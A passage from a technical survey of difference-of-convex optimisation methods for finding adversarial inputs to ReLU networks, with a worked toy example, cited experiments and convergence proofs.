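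Sankaranarayanan and Rengaswamy (2021), in *CDiNN*, get linear programs by changing the network instead. They build it as one convex network minus another, so g and h are known before training starts. For an ordinary network, curved activations make the subproblem non-linear but still convex. A Euclidean ball does the same by adding a convex quadratic constraint.

### Cost per step

Computing s takes only one forward and one backward pass, because h is a weighted sum of the network's activations. If a neuron is exactly at its kink, the backward pass can treat it as either active or inactive and still give a valid subgradient of h, as long as it makes the same choice everywhere that neuron appears.

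A PGD step takes the same two passes and does little else, so the linear program accounts for nearly all the extra computation in a DCA step. Sreekumar and colleagues acknowledge that the sequence of subproblems becomes the bottleneck of their method and limits it at larger scales. It helps that only the coefficients of x in the objective change from one iteration to the next. The previous solution therefore still satisfies every constraint, and a simplex solver, which moves from corner to corner, can resume from it.

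Peiris and Sukhorukova (2026), in *Difference of Convex (DC) approach for neural network approximation*, measured running times on a different task, fitting the weights of small ReLU and leaky ReLU networks to data. ADAMAX, a gradient method, needed a fraction of a second, while DCA took up to 30 minutes but often found better fits. On 370 segments of heart signals, DCA matched every data point exactly, while ADAMAX's largest error was about 0.5. On 1,000 segments with four hidden neurons, DCA did not finish within 30 minutes. Fitting requires a copy of every neuron for every data point, and by their formula the unfinished ReLU fit that minimises the largest error has 4,333 variables. The slowness does not carry over directly to attacks, because an attack on one input needs only one copy of the network.

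DCA also does not need exact solutions. Any x in the ball with M_k(x) < m(x_k) has a lower margin than x_k, so an attacker can interrupt the solver and test its current candidate. *Scalable DC Optimization via Adaptive Frank-Wolfe Algorithms* (Pokutta, 2025) uses a stopping rule from earlier work. The solver stops once the decrease in M_k so far is at least as large as its upper bound on the remaining decrease, which guarantees at least half the decrease an exact solution would give. On quadratic and assignment problems, Pokutta's combination of this rule with faster solvers ran more than 100 times faster than the baselines in some cases. That code uses a solver for smooth functions, but the rule needs only a bound on the remaining decrease, which linear programming solvers also provide.

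### Starting points and stopping rules

The final point often depends on the first one, as the two runs on the example show. Lipp and Boyd (2015), in *Variations and extension of the convex–concave procedure*, describe the usual remedy of running the method from several starting points and keeping the best result. Random starting points are easy to generate in a box. In the example, a start succeeds exactly when it is to the right of zero, so a random start succeeds half the time, and five independent starts all fail with probability 1/32. DCA can also start where a gradient attack stopped. Since no iteration raises the margin, the result cannot be worse than the attack's.

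The original input is an obvious starting point, but the next iterate can depend on which subgradient is chosen there. In the example, the original input is x = 0, where h has a kink and every number s from −0.5 to 1.5 is a subgradient. A positive s leads to x = 0.8 and a negative s to x = −1. Automatic differentiation software usually sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, which gives s = 0. The bound is then g itself, which equals 1 from −1 to 0.8, and the solver may return any point in that range, including x = 0 again.

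A different subgradient can restart such a stalled run. *A Globally Convergent Algorithm for Neural Network Parameter Optimization* (2024) does this for network training, using a 1998 result by Pham Dinh Tao and Le Thi Hoai An. If some subgradient of h at the stalled point is not a subgradient of g there, restarting with it strictly lowers the objective. At x = 0 the only subgradient of g is 0, so s = 1.5 qualifies and leads directly to x = 0.8. s = −0.5 also qualifies, but it leads to x = −1, where the margin is 0.5, down from 1. The run cannot be restarted from x = −1 because h has only one subgradient there.

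An attacker who needs only one adversarial input can stop at the first negative margin, but finding the lowest margin requires continuing. For that search, Lipp and Boyd suggest stopping when the objective improves by less than a small threshold. Pokutta measures progress by the DC gap, which is m(x_k) minus the minimum of M_k. Solving each subproblem gives this value without extra computation, and it is a lower bound on how much the next step will reduce the margin. At x = 0.2 in the example, the gap is 0.7 − (−0.2) = 0.9. It is zero at x = 0.8, but also at x = −1, where the margin is 0.7 above the lowest in the ball, so a zero gap is a reason to stop or restart.

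### Signed-gradient steps

When g is constant, a DCA step on a box is one of the simplest gradient attacks. In a network with one hidden layer, this happens if no neuron has a positive weight in the margin. The subproblem is then to minimise −s · x, and the solver can treat each coordinate separately. Coordinate i goes to the top of its interval if s_i is positive and to the bottom if s_i is negative. Since −s is the gradient of m, written ∇m, the next input is

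x₀ − ε sign(∇m(x_k)),

with the sign taken coordinate by coordinate.

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, derive the same formula for arbitrary networks. They replace the margin with its linear approximation at the original input and minimise that approximation over the ball. Using the training loss in place of the margin gives the fast gradient sign method, a standard one-step attack.

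When g is constant, the margin is concave, so the linear approximation is an upper bound and the step cannot raise the margin. This guarantee does not hold for most networks. In the example, the slope at x = 0.2 is −1.5, so the signed step goes all the way to x = 1. The linear approximation predicts a margin of −0.5 there, but the true margin is 0.3 because the third neuron becomes active at 0.8 and raises the margin again. DCA keeps that neuron in g and stops at 0.8.

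Attackers usually limit this kind of overshoot by taking many short signed steps. A signed step of length α, clipped to the ball, minimises the linear approximation over the part of the ball within α of the current input. A region limited in this way is called a trust region. The convex-concave procedure needs no trust region because its bound holds everywhere, which Lipp and Boyd count among its advantages.

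### Projected gradient descent

PGD with plain gradient steps is a case of DCA if the margin is smooth. Suppose that, for some constant L, the gradients of m at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Networks with tanh or softplus activations meet this condition on the ball. Then (L/2)‖x‖² − m(x) is convex, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x, because the quadratic curves upwards at least as strongly as m does. This gives the split

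g(x) = (L/2)‖x‖² and h(x) = (L/2)‖x‖² − m(x).

Maskan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Frank-Wolfe for Structured Nonconvex Optimization*, work out what DCA does with it. The gradient of h at x_k is s = L x_k − ∇m(x_k), and completing the square turns the subproblem's objective into

(L/2)‖x − (x_k − ∇m(x_k)/L)‖² + constant.

The minimiser of the DCA subproblem is the point of the ball nearest to x_k − ∇m(x_k)/L. Each DCA iteration therefore takes a gradient step of size 1/L and projects the result onto the ball, which is exactly PGD. For a box, the projection clips each coordinate. Sun and colleagues interpret the same derivation as requiring a step size η small enough for ‖x‖²/(2η) − m(x) to be convex.

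The upper bound in this case is m(x_k) + ∇m(x_k) · (x − x_k) + (L/2)‖x − x_k‖². Its shape is fixed, and its position depends only on the margin and gradient at x_k. The bound from the network's own split keeps all of g, including every kink, which allows longer steps but requires a linear program for each one.

The derivation fails for ReLU margins because no constant L works for them. At x = 0.8, the slope of the example margin jumps from −1.5 to 2.5. The slope of h(x) = (L/2)x² − m(x) therefore drops by 4 there for any L, so h is not convex. Its tangent lines can then rise above it, and the supposed upper bound can fall below the margin. A gradient step of size 0.1 from x = 0.75 goes to x = 0.9 and raises the margin from −0.125 to 0.05, so the search moves from an adversarial input to a correctly classified one. Downward kinks in m cause no problem because the minus sign turns them into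 upward kinks in h.

Maskan and colleagues also consider the opposite split, with g(x) = m(x) + (L/2)‖x‖² and h(x) = (L/2)‖x‖². DCA then becomes the proximal point method, which minimises m(x) + (L/2)‖x − x_k‖² at each step. With this split, the downward kinks cause trouble, such as the peak of the example margin at x = 0.

An attacker can still use a quadratic with a ReLU network by adding it to both parts of a split that already works. With 5x² added to both parts of the example's sorted split, s is 1.5 + 10x_k for x_k between 0 and 0.8, and the subproblem's solution is the smaller of x_k + 0.15 and 0.8. From x = 0.2, DCA now moves to 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 takes the same four steps, since the slope of the margin is −1.5 throughout. DCA then stays at 0.8 because g includes the kink there. Gradient descent, with the slope of ReLU at zero set to 0, continues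 to 0.95 and then goes to 0.7, 0.85, 0.6, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.65 before returning to 0.8 and repeating the cycle.

The extra quadratic shortens the steps because it raises the upper bound by 5(x − x_k)², which makes distant inputs look worse than they are. The additional terms that deep networks put into both g and h can have the same effect. A line search can recover some of the lost distance. Lipp and Boyd's version keeps multiplying the step length as long as the true objective does not rise and the constraints hold. From x = 0.2, the first step has length 0.15. Doubling it twice gives 0.6, which leads to x = 0.8, and a third doubling would leave the ball. Each trial needs only a forward pass, which takes little computation compared with solving another linear program. Pokutta saw no significant further gain from a line search in initial experiments, but those experiments used other problems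 and already had fast solvers for the subproblems.

### Frank–Wolfe methods

A Frank–Wolfe method minimises a function over a convex set by solving only linear subproblems. Each iteration finds the point v in the set that minimises the function's linear approximation, then moves a fraction γ of the way from the current point to v. Pokutta describes a standard choice, γ = 2/(t + 2), where t counts the iterations from zero. On a box, v is the corner that a full signed-gradient step would reach. The first iteration has γ = 1, so it takes that full step. From x = 0.2 in the example, the method goes to 1, then to −1/3 and −2/3, and continues towards −1 without testing an adversarial input. The theory behind this choice of γ assumes a smooth function, but the example margin is not smooth.

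Maskan and colleagues report that Yurtsever and Sra established a closer connection between DCA and Frank–Wolfe in 2022. They introduce a variable t and minimise t − h(x) over all pairs (x, t) with x in the ball and t ≥ g(x). At the optimum t equals g(x), so this is equivalent to the original problem. The new objective is concave and the allowed set is convex. Replacing h with its linear approximation leaves t − s · x to minimise, and the best t for each x is g(x), so Frank–Wolfe's linear subproblem is the DCA subproblem. A concave function that starts to fall along a straight line keeps falling, so the best step size is γ = 1, the full step to the subproblem's solution. For a ReLU network and a box, the allowed set has flat faces. In the example its corners are (−1, 1), (0.8, 1) and (1, 1.8), the same three as in the linear program above, with t = 1 + 4u.

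Pokutta and Maskan et al. instead use Frank–Wolfe to solve each DCA subproblem. This helps when projecting a point back onto the allowed set takes a lot of computation. It helps little for an adversarial attack on a box, where projection is just clipping and takes about as little work as choosing a corner. Both papers also assume that g is smooth, which rules out the split of a ReLU network unless g is smoothed first.

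### The minimum-distance form

The distance form minimizes ‖x − x₀‖, where ‖·‖ is now the chosen distance, and the margin appears only in the constraint m(x) ≤ 0. Seck, Loosli and colleagues proposed DCA for this form in *Difference-of-Convex Algorithm applied to adversarial robustness verification* (2019), four years before Awasthi and Mao's paper. Their formulation keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 and requires the network's top class to differ from the true one.

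The convex-concave procedure replaces the constraint m(x) ≤ 0 with the convex constraint M_k(x) ≤ 0. Because M_k is never below m, every input that satisfies the new constraint is either adversarial or a tie. If distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate, each subproblem is again a linear program, with one extra variable r that bounds every coordinate's change. With x_k = 0.2 in the example, the new constraint allows every x from 2/3 to 0.88, and the nearest to the original input is x = 2/3, which is the true solution.

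Balda and colleagues also give a simpler method that replaces the whole margin in the constraint with its linear approximation. This is equivalent to a single step of the DeepFool attack. Here that step also gives x = 2/3, because the third neuron is inactive until 0.8. In general, a DeepFool step can end at an input that is not adversarial, because a linear approximation of m need not be an upper bound on m.

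The convex constraint can be impossible to satisfy. At x_k = −0.2, it becomes 1 + 0.5x + 4 ReLU(x − 0.8) ≤ 0, which no x between −1 and 1 satisfies. Lipp and Boyd's basic procedure avoids this by starting from a point that satisfies the original constraint, which ensures that every later point does too. An attack can start from any input that the network assigns to the rival class, however far it is from x₀. From x = 0.8, the next step goes to 2/3.

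Penalty CCP removes this requirement by allowing violations at a price. Each subproblem is to

minimise ‖x − x₀‖ + τσ subject to M_k(x) ≤ σ and σ ≥ 0.

The slack σ measures how far the convex constraint is violated, and τ is the penalty per unit of violation. Lipp and Boyd start with a small τ and multiply it by a fixed factor greater than 1 after every iteration, up to a maximum. The small initial penalty lets the search pass through inputs that violate the constraint on the way to better ones, so they consider the method worth using even when a feasible starting point is known. The maximum prevents numerical problems and makes the method converge even if it never finds a feasible point.

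The example shows how the penalty weight τ affects the solution. In the subproblem at x_k = 0.2, each unit moved to the right adds 1 to the distance and removes 1.5 from the slack, until the slack reaches zero at x = 2/3. If τ is above 2/3, the solution is x = 2/3. If τ is below 2/3, the solution is x = 0, with a slack of 1. In general, the threshold for τ is the rate at which the smallest distance grows as the constraint tightens. Nobody knows this rate in advance, so τ has to increase.

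From x_k = −0.2, the bound falls only towards the left, by 0.5 per unit, so moving left is worthwhile only if τ is above 2. At τ = 4 the search goes to x = −1 and stays there with a slack of 0.5, so it never finds an adversarial input. At τ = 1 it returns to x = 0. If it then uses s = 1.5 and doubles τ, the next step reaches x = 2/3. A low initial τ lets this run succeed, but only with the right subgradient s at the kink. With s = 0, the search stays at x = 0 for any τ, and with s = −0.5 it ends at x = −1 once τ exceeds 2. Lipp and Boyd warn that the choice of subgradient can affect performance and that the method may settle at a point that violates the constraint.

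Sreekumar and colleagues change the rule for raising the penalty weight. They run the actual network on each candidate and raise the penalty weight only if the true constraint is violated by more than a tolerance. This is more accurate than checking the slack, because M_k can be positive at an input where the margin is already negative. They stop when two consecutive valid candidates have nearly the same objective value. Lipp and Boyd stop when the penalised objective has nearly stopped improving, provided that the total slack is close to zero or the penalty weight has reached its maximum.

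Constraints that are convex from the start, such as the limits on pixel values, do not need slack. Lipp and Boyd note that enforcing them strictly shrinks the search region and may speed up convergence, while allowing small violations may help the search reach a better part of a non-convex constraint. They advise against removing the slack from a non-convex constraint once it is satisfied, because in their experiments this seemed to confine the search too early.

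The requirement of Seck and colleagues covers all rivals at once: at least one of the margins m_j = g_j − h_j must be zero or less. The smallest of these margins is also a DC function, because

min_j (g_j − h_j) = Σ_k g_k − max_j (h_j + Σ_(k≠j) g_k).

A single run can therefore attack every class together. At each step, the subgradient comes from the rival whose margin is currently smallest. The combined bound is looser than the bounds for separate runs, because it includes the errors from replacing both that rival's h_j and every other rival's g_k with linear functions. For a ten-class network, the tighter bounds require nine runs, one for each rival.

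## Relaxing the ReLU conditions and penalising violations

Liu and Dvorkin (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, get a DC problem without splitting the whole network into g and h. They treat each neuron's output as a separate variable, let it differ from the correct ReLU value, and add a penalty to the objective for each violation. They developed the method for scheduling electricity demand and did not test it on adversarial inputs, but we can use it to search for them by replacing their objective with the margin.

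### ReLU as a complementarity condition

Let a be the input of a neuron and y its output. Then y = ReLU(a) exactly when some number v satisfies

y = a + v, y ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 and yv = 0.

If a is positive, y = a and v = 0. If a is negative, y = 0 and v = −a. The requirement that at least one of two non-negative numbers be zero is a complementarity condition. It is the only non-convex part, because the other three conditions are linear. Exact solvers can enforce it with a binary variable per neuron. Liu and Dvorkin instead drop it and add ρyv to the objective, where ρ > 0 is the penalty weight. For fixed-ball search, the problem becomes

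minimise β + r · y_L + ρ Σ_i y_i · v_i

over all x in the perturbation ball, subject to y_i = W_i y_(i−1) + b_i + v_i, y_i ≥ 0 and v_i ≥ 0 for every layer i, with y_0 = x. Here r contains the output weights of the true class minus those of the rival. (The network-level split called this vector v.) The penalty is zero exactly when every neuron has its correct value, and β + r · y_L is then the true margin.

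The penalty is a DC function because

ρyv = (ρ/4)(y + v)² − (ρ/4)(y − v)².

DCA replaces the second square with its linear approximation at the current values, y_i^k and v_i^k. The subproblem is to

minimise β + r · y_L + (ρ/4) Σ_i ‖y_i + v_i‖² − (ρ/2) Σ_i (y_i^k − v_i^k) · (y_i − v_i)

under the same constraints. With a box-shaped ball, this is a convex quadratic program.

Substituting v = y − a turns the constraints into y ≥ a and y ≥ 0, the same inequalities as in the linear program of Sreekumar and colleagues. In that program, the coefficients of g automatically keep y from rising above the true activation, whereas here the penalty does so only if ρ is large enough.

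The split comes from research on linear programs with complementarity constraints. Jara-Moroni, Pang and Wächter examined three such penalties in *A Study of the Difference-of-Convex Approach for Solving Linear Programs* (2016), and Liu and Dvorkin adapted their analysis to neural networks. *On solving difference of convex functions programs with linear complementarity constraints* (2023) extends the approach to differentiable DC objectives and uses four penalty functions.

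In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021) tested the complementarity formulation directly on adversarial inputs, though with a different solver, Ipopt, which is designed for general smooth non-linear problems. They kept the complementarity condition as a constraint, requiring the sum of all products yv to be at most zero. They used the distance form, which works because the scores are linear in the neuron variables. For each of 100 handwritten digits and each of ten networks with 20 to 200 hidden neurons, they searched for the nearest image that the network would classify as a zero. Each search started from an image that the network already classified as a zero, and all 1,000 searches found another that was closer to the original digit. The average search time per network ranged from 0.3 to 57 seconds.

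### False margins and the forward pass

While any ReLU condition is violated, β + r · y_L need not be the margin of any real input. In the example margin, let y₁, y₂ and y₃ stand for ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x − 0.8). The solver's margin is then 1 − 1.5y₁ − 0.5y₂ + 4y₃, and raising y₁ above its correct value lowers it. With ρ = 1, DCA takes these steps from x = −0.2:

| Iteration | x | y₁ | v₁ | Solver's margin | True margin |
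|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.35 | −0.725 | −0.2 |

After one iteration, the solver's margin is negative, but the network still classifies x = 0.4 correctly. The solver's y₁ exceeds its correct value of 0.4 by 0.55, which accounts for most of the error. In a deeper network, the wrong value would also enter the next layer and could distort every later neuron.

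The attacker removes the error by discarding y and v and running the network on x to compute the true margin. Since the subproblem keeps x inside the ball, a negative true margin proves that x is adversarial, whatever the values of y and v. For example, x = 0.8 is the best adversarial input in the ball, even though the conditions are still violated there. Liu and Dvorkin consider solutions with violated conditions useless for scheduling, but an attacker can still use them because only the input matters.

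Even after the solver converges, its solution still needs to be checked with a forward pass. With ρ = 0.6, the penalised problem has a local minimum at x = −1 with y₁ = 0.75. The solver's margin there is −0.625, but the true margin is 0.5, so an attacker who trusted the solver would wrongly report x = −1 as adversarial.

The run with ρ = 1 also crossed the peak at x = 0, whereas DCA on the network's own split went from x = −0.2 to x = −1 and stayed there, as did the penalised version with ρ = 3. A low penalty weight can therefore help the search leave a poor region. Lipp and Boyd start their penalty low for the same reason.

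A high weight ρ makes the steps shorter. Since y − v = a, replacing the second square with its linear approximation adds (ρ/4)(a − a^k)² to the objective for each neuron, where a^k is the neuron's current input. Each iteration therefore penalises changes to the neurons' inputs in proportion to ρ. From x = 0.2 in the example, DCA needs two steps to reach x = 0.8 with ρ = 3, six with ρ = 10 and sixty with ρ = 100. With the network's own split, it needs only one step. *Methods for Linear Programs with Complementarity Constraints* (Jara-Moroni, 2018) also describes this quadratic split as inherently slow and adds an active-set method to speed it up.

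### Choosing the penalty weight

Liu and Dvorkin look for the smallest weight that still enforces the ReLU conditions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random input, run the network on it, and record which neurons are active. If any neuron's input is exactly zero, draw again.
2. Fix this activation pattern by requiring v = 0 for active neurons and y = 0 for inactive ones. Minimising the objective is now a linear program.
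3. Compute a lower bound ρ̄ on the weight from the program's dual variables.
4. Run DCA with a weight of at least ρ̄, and adjust the weight until the result satisfies all the conditions.

The linear program in the second step minimises the margin over one linear region of the network, the set of inputs that share an activation pattern. Optimising directly over such regions can be an attack in itself. Croce and Hein (2018) take this approach in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, and in 17 of 18 experiments it improved on the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based method, by up to 9 per cent.

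A dual variable measures how fast the optimal value changes when a constraint is loosened slightly. For an active neuron, the relevant constraint is v = 0, with dual variable μ^v. For an inactive neuron, it is y = 0, with dual variable μ^y. A negative dual variable means that violating the condition would lower the margin. The penalty for a small violation is ρ times the violation times the neuron's other variable, so violating the condition stops being worthwhile once ρ is large enough. This gives

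ρ̄ = the largest of 0, −μ^y/v for every neuron with v > 0, and −μ^v/y for every neuron with y > 0.

In the example, suppose the random input is x = 0.2. The first neuron is active and the other two are inactive, as for all inputs between 0 and 0.8. The linear program's solution is x = 0.8. At that point, each unit increase in v₁ from zero would lower the solver's margin by 1.5 and add a penalty of 0.8ρ, so ρ must be at least 1.5/0.8 = 1.875. The second neuron requires only 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the bound is 1.875. This explains why y₁ was still wrong at x = 0.8 with ρ = 1.

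The argument shows that when ρ ≥ ρ̄, the linear program's solution is also a stationary point of the penalised problem, meaning that it satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. Liu and Dvorkin acknowledge that this does not show that DCA will reach that point, or any point that satisfies the ReLU conditions. They claim only that if DCA's result satisfies the conditions, it is a stationary point of the original problem. In slides for an October 2025 talk, they justify the final adjustment of ρ only by intuition and their experiments. A similar gap exists for a related penalty, ρ min(y, v). According to *Randomized Branch Methods with Inexact Subproblems for Bouligand Stationarity* (2026), an earlier result connects the local minima of the penalised and original problems only at points that already satisfy the complementarity conditions.

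The bound also depends on the random input. If that input is x = −0.2, the linear program's solution is x = −1 and the bound is only 1.5. Multiplying the bound by 1.2, the low end of the range that Liu and Dvorkin recommend, gives 1.8, which is still too low to enforce the conditions at x = 0.8.

The formula for ρ̄ can also fail when the linear program's solution puts a neuron exactly at its kink, where its input is zero. Liu and Dvorkin exclude such neurons at the random input, but a linear program often stops at the edge of a region, where some neuron is at its kink. Suppose the coefficient 4 in the example margin were 1. The margin would then keep falling after x = 0.8, but the linear program for inputs between 0 and 0.8 would still stop there. The formula would again give ρ̄ = 1.875, although no weight makes x = 0.8 stationary, because a small step to the right lowers the margin without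 violating any condition. Jara-Moroni avoids this with a stricter definition, which uses the activation pattern at the solution and lets a neuron at its kink move either way. For an attacker, ρ̄ is therefore best treated as a first guess.

### Two power-grid experiments

Liu and Dvorkin tested the method on a problem in which an operator divides a given amount of electricity demand among data centres. Prices vary by location and depend on the demand. A trained network predicts the total bill from the demands, and DCA searches for the division with the lowest predicted bill.

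The smaller test used a five-node model of a power grid with three data centres. The network had two hidden layers of 50 neurons, small enough for the commercial solver Gurobi to find the exact optimum, which was a bill of $194,400. The procedure gave a weight of ρ̄ = 110.5. With 1.5 times that weight, DCA satisfied all the ReLU conditions and matched Gurobi's optimum with an error below 10⁻⁶. With smaller weights, the runs that converged ended at points that violated some of the conditions. Larger weights increased the number of iterations by an order of magnitude, and at 20 times the successful weight, DCA reached a valid but worse solution. This is consistent with the short steps described above, which make the result depend more on the starting point.

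The larger test used ten data centres on a 118-node grid and a neural network with five hidden layers and 1,000 neurons in total. Finding the exact optimum would have taken too much computation, so Liu and Dvorkin compared DCA with 50 randomly chosen divisions of the demand. In 47 cases, DCA converged and the predicted bill roughly agreed with a model of the actual grid. The savings were small in 23 of these cases, where the grid had little congestion and prices were nearly the same everywhere. They were significant in the other 24. The remaining three cases were unresolved.

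Each iteration took about 0.37 seconds. Runs needed just under 10,000 iterations on average, or about an hour, and most finished within 100,000, which would take about ten hours. Multiplying the weight by five slowed convergence in 46 of the 47 cases.

The first test shows that DCA can find a global optimum through a network of 100 neurons, but it is a single problem with three inputs. The second shows that the method still runs with 1,000 neurons, but the quality of its solutions is unknown because there is no exact optimum to compare them with. An image attack would have hundreds of inputs or more, but it could stop at the first negative margin, and its success would not depend on how well the network matches anything outside itself.

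### Epigraph lifting

No single weight ρ in the penalty ρyv is high enough for every input. In the example, the first neuron needs ρ ≥ 1.5/x at a positive input x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. Lage, Wong and Ehrhardt (2026), in *Taming Nonconvexity with Epigraph Lifting*, avoid this problem with a linear penalty. They replace each equation z = ReLU(a) with the inequality z ≥ ReLU(a) and add ρ(z − ReLU(a)) to the objective. The method is named after the epigraph of a function, the set of points on or above its graph.

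In the earlier notation, z is y, and the excess z − ReLU(a) equals min(y, v). This excess is also a DC function, since z is linear and ReLU(a) is convex in the variables. DCA replaces ReLU(a) with a linear lower bound at the current point. If the objective is a margin and the allowed inputs form a box, each subproblem is then a linear program.

Lage and colleagues prove that above a finite threshold, the penalised minimum equals the network's true output at every input. For a ReLU network, the threshold is the largest of a set of products, one for each hidden layer. Each product is the largest absolute output weight multiplied by the norms of the weight matrices between that layer and the output, where the norm is the largest column sum of absolute weights. The formula gives 4 for the example, although 1.5 is enough because only neurons with negative output weights need a penalty. In deep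 networks the products can become very large, like the coefficients in the network-level split.

Lage and colleagues start with a low ρ, solve the problem with DCA, and use the result as the starting point for a higher ρ, repeating this until ρ reaches the threshold. The low weights are meant to help DCA reach a good solution. This cannot help when the objective is a margin from a single hidden layer. If ρ is smaller than the magnitude of some negative output weight, raising that neuron's z lowers the objective without limit. If ρ is at least that large for every neuron, the penalty is already exact. Lage and colleagues note that the lifted problem can become unbounded when the penalty is too weak, and mention restricting the variables directly as an alternative. Their tests on small random networks used output weights between 0 and 1, which rules out this failure, but a margin usually has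 output weights of both signs.

Lage and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's work on adversarial attacks as an example of optimising through a network with fixed weights, but they run their experiments on other tasks. On small random problems with one or two inputs, the average distance from the optimal value was about 0.2 for Adam, a gradient method, and 10⁻⁵·⁶ for their method. When they filled in missing pixels in ten photographs, their method reached a lower objective value than Adam every time, averaging 1.19 against 1.47. They write that the DC structure lets them solve each intermediate problem globally, but DCA guarantees this only for the convex subproblems.

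### Relaxing the choice of class

Seck and colleagues applied a penalty to a different part of the distance form, the requirement that the network predict a wrong class. To express this requirement, they introduce a number p_k for each class k, equal to 1 for the predicted class and 0 for all others, and a variable t for the highest score. The constraints are

t ≥ f_k(x) and t ≤ f_k(x) + (1 − p_k)C for every class k,

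where C is a large constant. The p_k must add up to 1, and p_k must be 0 for the true class. If p_k = 1, the two inequalities force t = f_k(x), so class k has the highest score. If p_k = 0, the second inequality has no effect.

The method then allows every p_k to take any value between 0 and 1 and adds the sum of p_k(1 − p_k) to the distance. Each term in the sum is zero when p_k is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Each term is also a DC function, p_k − p_k², so DCA can linearise the square.

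The slides show no weight in front of the penalty, and without one the formulation can fail. Suppose the true class leads one rival by 5 at the original image, and C = 100. Setting p_k to 0.95 for that rival and 0.05 for another satisfies all the constraints without changing the image, provided C is also large enough for the remaining classes. The penalty is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so the unchanged image has a lower objective value than any adversarial input farther away than 0.095. A larger C makes the penalty smaller, so its weight would have to grow with C.

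The relaxation also removes only the binary variables that select the class. The scores f_k(x) are still non-convex functions of the image, and the slides do not specify how to represent them. Either the network-level split or the complementarity formulation could be used to represent them. Seck and colleagues report no experiment, so it is untested whether their formulation finds adversarial inputs in practice.

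## What convergence is proved, and to what kind of point

Several proven guarantees for DCA hold from any starting input. They limit how slowly the search can progress and describe the kind of input where it can end, but none ensures that this input is adversarial.

The proofs are simpler if g is set to infinity outside the perturbation ball. This keeps g convex and gives it extra subgradients at the edge. In the example, every s ≤ 0 is a subgradient of g at x = −1, because the line through (−1, 1) with slope s stays on or below the graph of g throughout the ball.

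### Descent

No iteration can raise the margin, because

m(x_(k+1)) ≤ M_k(x_(k+1)) ≤ M_k(x_k) = m(x_k).

This argument needs no smoothness, step size or favourable start.

If the margin stays the same, all the terms are equal, so x_k also minimises M_k. Then s is a subgradient of both g and h at x_k, so x_k is a critical point. Every DCA step therefore either lowers the margin or starts from a critical point.

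Pham Dinh and Le Thi give a stronger bound for strongly convex parts. A function is strongly convex with constant ρ if it remains convex after subtracting (ρ/2)‖x‖². If g and h have constants ρ_g and ρ_h, each step lowers the margin by at least

((ρ_g + ρ_h)/2) ‖x_(k+1) − x_k‖².

The h part of this decrease arises because, at x_(k+1), a strongly convex h exceeds its linear lower bound by at least (ρ_h/2)‖x_(k+1) − x_k‖². The g part arises because M_k is at least (ρ_g/2)‖x_(k+1) − x_k‖² higher at x_k than at its minimiser.

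A ReLU network's own split is piecewise linear, so both constants are zero and the bound only guarantees that the margin does not rise. Adding (λ/2)‖x‖² to both parts makes both constants at least λ. In the example, adding 5x² to both parts gives λ = 10, and the step from 0.2 to 0.35 lowers the margin from 0.7 to 0.475, a decrease of exactly 10 × 0.15² = 0.225.

Since the margin cannot fall below its minimum in the ball, the squared step lengths have a finite sum, so the steps shrink to zero. The inputs might still drift without settling, but Pham Dinh and Le Thi note that a bounded sequence with shrinking steps settles if it has only finitely many limit points. A limit point is an input that the search keeps returning to, ever more closely. They prove that every limit point of DCA is critical if the inputs and subgradients stay bounded. Both conditions hold in an attack, because the ball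 bounds the inputs and the network's weights bound the subgradients of h.

### The 1/K rate

Each step lowers the margin by at least the DC gap, Δ_k = m(x_k) − min M_k, which is zero exactly when the chosen s is a subgradient of both parts. Adding up K steps gives

Δ_0 + Δ_1 + … + Δ_(K−1) ≤ m(x_0) − m(x_K) ≤ m(x_0) − m*,

where x_0 is the starting input and m* is the lowest margin in the ball. The smallest gap is at most the average, so

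smallest Δ_k ≤ (m(x_0) − m*)/K.

If the starting margin is 10 above its lowest value, at least one of the first 100 gaps is 0.1 or less. Pokutta presents this argument for a smooth g, but no step uses smoothness, so it also holds for ReLU networks. Pokutta credits the rate to two independent papers, by Yurtsever and Sra in 2022 and by Abbaszadehpeivasti and colleagues in 2023. The 1997 theory had proved convergence without a rate.

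A small gap does not mean that the margin is close to its minimum, as the zero gap at x = −1 showed.

Solvers usually return approximate solutions. If every solution comes within δ of the minimum of M_k, each step lowers the margin by at least Δ_k − δ, so a single step can raise the margin by up to δ. The bound becomes (m(x_0) − m*)/K + δ. With δ = 0.05 in the same case, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes 200 iterations instead of 100, and no number of iterations guarantees a gap of 0.05.

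Pokutta's stopping rule, which guarantees at least half of the exact decrease, avoids both problems. The bound becomes 2(m(x_0) − m*)/K. A gap of 0.1 again takes 200 iterations, but a gap of 0.05 takes 400, and the margin never rises. A stricter rule that guarantees 90 per cent of the decrease would multiply the exact bound by only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, but each subproblem would take longer to solve.

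### Finite termination

Pham Dinh and Le Thi also report that DCA converges in finitely many steps if g or h is piecewise linear. Both are piecewise linear for a ReLU network. When h is piecewise linear, finite convergence follows from a counting argument.

The backward pass that computes s treats every neuron as either active or inactive. Each such pattern gives one linear function ℓ, so there are only finitely many possible linear lower bounds on h. Since M_k = g − ℓ, its minimum over the ball depends only on ℓ. Call this minimum b(ℓ), and let ℓ_k be the function used in iteration k. While the gap is positive,

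b(ℓ_k) < m(x_k) ≤ b(ℓ_(k−1)).

The first inequality means that the gap is positive, and the second means that the previous step lowered the margin to its bound or below. The values b(ℓ_k) therefore keep falling, so no linear function can appear twice. The gap is zero by the time the search has used them all.

From x = 0.2 in the example, this takes one step. But the network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has 2^192 patterns, more than 10^57, so the 1/K bound is more informative for any realistic number of iterations. The counting argument also requires exact solutions and a piecewise linear h. It no longer applies if a quadratic is added to both parts, because h then has infinitely many possible linear lower bounds.

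### Four kinds of end point

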